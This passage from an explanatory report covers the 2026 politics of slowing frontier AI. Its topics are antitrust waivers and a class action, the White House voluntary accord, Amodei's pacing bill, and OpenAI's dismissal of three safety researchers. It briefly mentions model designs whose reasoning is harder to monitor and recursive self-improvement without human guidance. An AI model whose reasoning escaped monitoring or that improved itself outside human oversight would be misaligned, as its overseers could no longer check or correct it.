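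Amodei raised the problem in his essay, writing that government mediation would be helpful "for antitrust reasons" and that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. According to Miller, the waiver would let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development. An American waiver would leave European competition law in place, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, noted that Europe "has nobody to ask" for one.

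On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Lehane confirmed the existing work with Anthropic and DeepMind. On 18 September four chatbot subscribers filed a class action, Buist v. Anthropic, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and want triple damages and a court order for the companies to stop.

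The subscribers rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he understood that coordination was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows he intended to go ahead regardless. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake.

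An obvious weakness in the case is that on 12 September Altman firmly accepted only Amodei's proposal on outside evaluators, and admitting evaluators does not by itself slow a product. The subscribers will probably need evidence that the companies agreed on speed, which may be hard to find because each company has only described stopping its own work. Their position would be stronger if Lehane's weeks of joint work included talks about when to train or release models.

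Congress could remove the antitrust risk by passing an exemption. Regulators could also issue guidance, and a contributor to Lawfare suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission say they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would help companies share research, but it might not cover an agreement to limit speed, and private customers could still sue. A law that set the same limit for every company would be a simpler solution, because companies would be following a rule instead of making an agreement with each other. Amodei wrote that regulation covering all frontier companies in the United States would be the most effective method of pacing.

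The request for an antitrust waiver had little support in Washington. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether it would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance without an exemption suits companies that want to share safety information, but would leave those that want to slow down together exposed to lawsuits.

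### The response in Washington

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, replied to Amodei four days later. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended" to let them form a cartel. He also questioned METR's independence and predicted that a framework designed by the companies would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

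Sacks was right that a company may slow down on its own whenever it likes, as Steven Sinofsky had argued in July. But this does not answer Amodei's claim that slowing down alone gives the lead to someone less careful. And if a joint slowdown would amount to a cartel, as Sacks's wording implies, the companies had good reason to ask for legal protection before attempting one.

On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with six of them: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.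 House Speaker Mike Johnson stressed that the accord was voluntary, and Trump called it "morally" binding, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

None of these promises sets a pace for AI development or provides for a halt. The outside evaluators resemble Amodei's first step, and Zuckerberg's signature brought in the one large American developer that had stayed out of the September pledges. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the executives accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On the same day, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place.

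The president's tone softened somewhat during the autumn, as he moved from denying the danger of AI to acknowledging it, but he still did not accept the case for slowing down. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

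China was no more receptive. Alberto reports that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei did get some encouragement on his third step, and welcomed American moves, announced during a Chinese state visit in September, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would be a modest form of cooperation, but it may help the two governments discuss verification later.

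Members of Congress responded more warmly to Coxon than the president did. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations and regulation, and within days Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also wanted a regulatory agency and described the warnings from inside the industry as "a wake-up call". These proposals could lead to rules on the pace of AI development, but Congress would first have to create an agency and give it that power.

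Amodei outlined his own bill on 30 November. It would require companies to assess risks, test and audit their models, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance, and let the government regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He wanted any federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

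### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers while companies were promising to open themselves to outside evaluators, after a dispute that partly concerned the researchers' contacts with one such evaluator. The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had lost their jobs over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three researchers published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI publicly defended its decision the next day.

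All three were close to the subject of this dispute. Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The three write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang also coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed that statement, up from 330 on its first day.

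OpenAI says the researchers committed a "significant breach of trust". It told NPR that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not "terminate employees for raising concerns", according to NPR's report, carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

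The researchers gave quite different accounts. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said the only reason the company gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it provided no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work, could not get the IT department to remove that access, and had told an executive when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

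In their letter, the three also deny leaking information to the news site The Information for an article about new OpenAI designs whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They say they talked to outside groups in coordination with board members and senior executives, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the specific breaches, though it may have legal reasons for withholding them, and Wang accepts that she opened at least one message she should not have seen. But if OpenAI gave Korbak no details, he could not answer the accusation, and his colleagues could not learn what to avoid. This is the researchers' central complaint. They write that if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is".

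A rule that nobody can find can silence people, whatever its purpose. The embedded evaluators that the executives promised will need frank answers from employees, who may say less after seeing the evaluator's main contact lose his job. That same week, Brockman had signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf. The accord commits companies to working with an outside evaluator.

The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its commitment to outside auditors, make sure people can still monitor its most advanced models, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. Wang replied, "Let's see how that pans out."

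Wang urged current employees to "take a stand now", warning that they could be next. NPR mentions no collective response from colleagues and no complaint to the National Labor Relations Board. A complaint would face the usual obstacle that the Board might treat conversations with METR about dangerous models as concerning the company's product, not the researchers' working conditions. California's whistleblower rules for frontier developers may not help either, because they do not cover reports to a non-profit evaluator.
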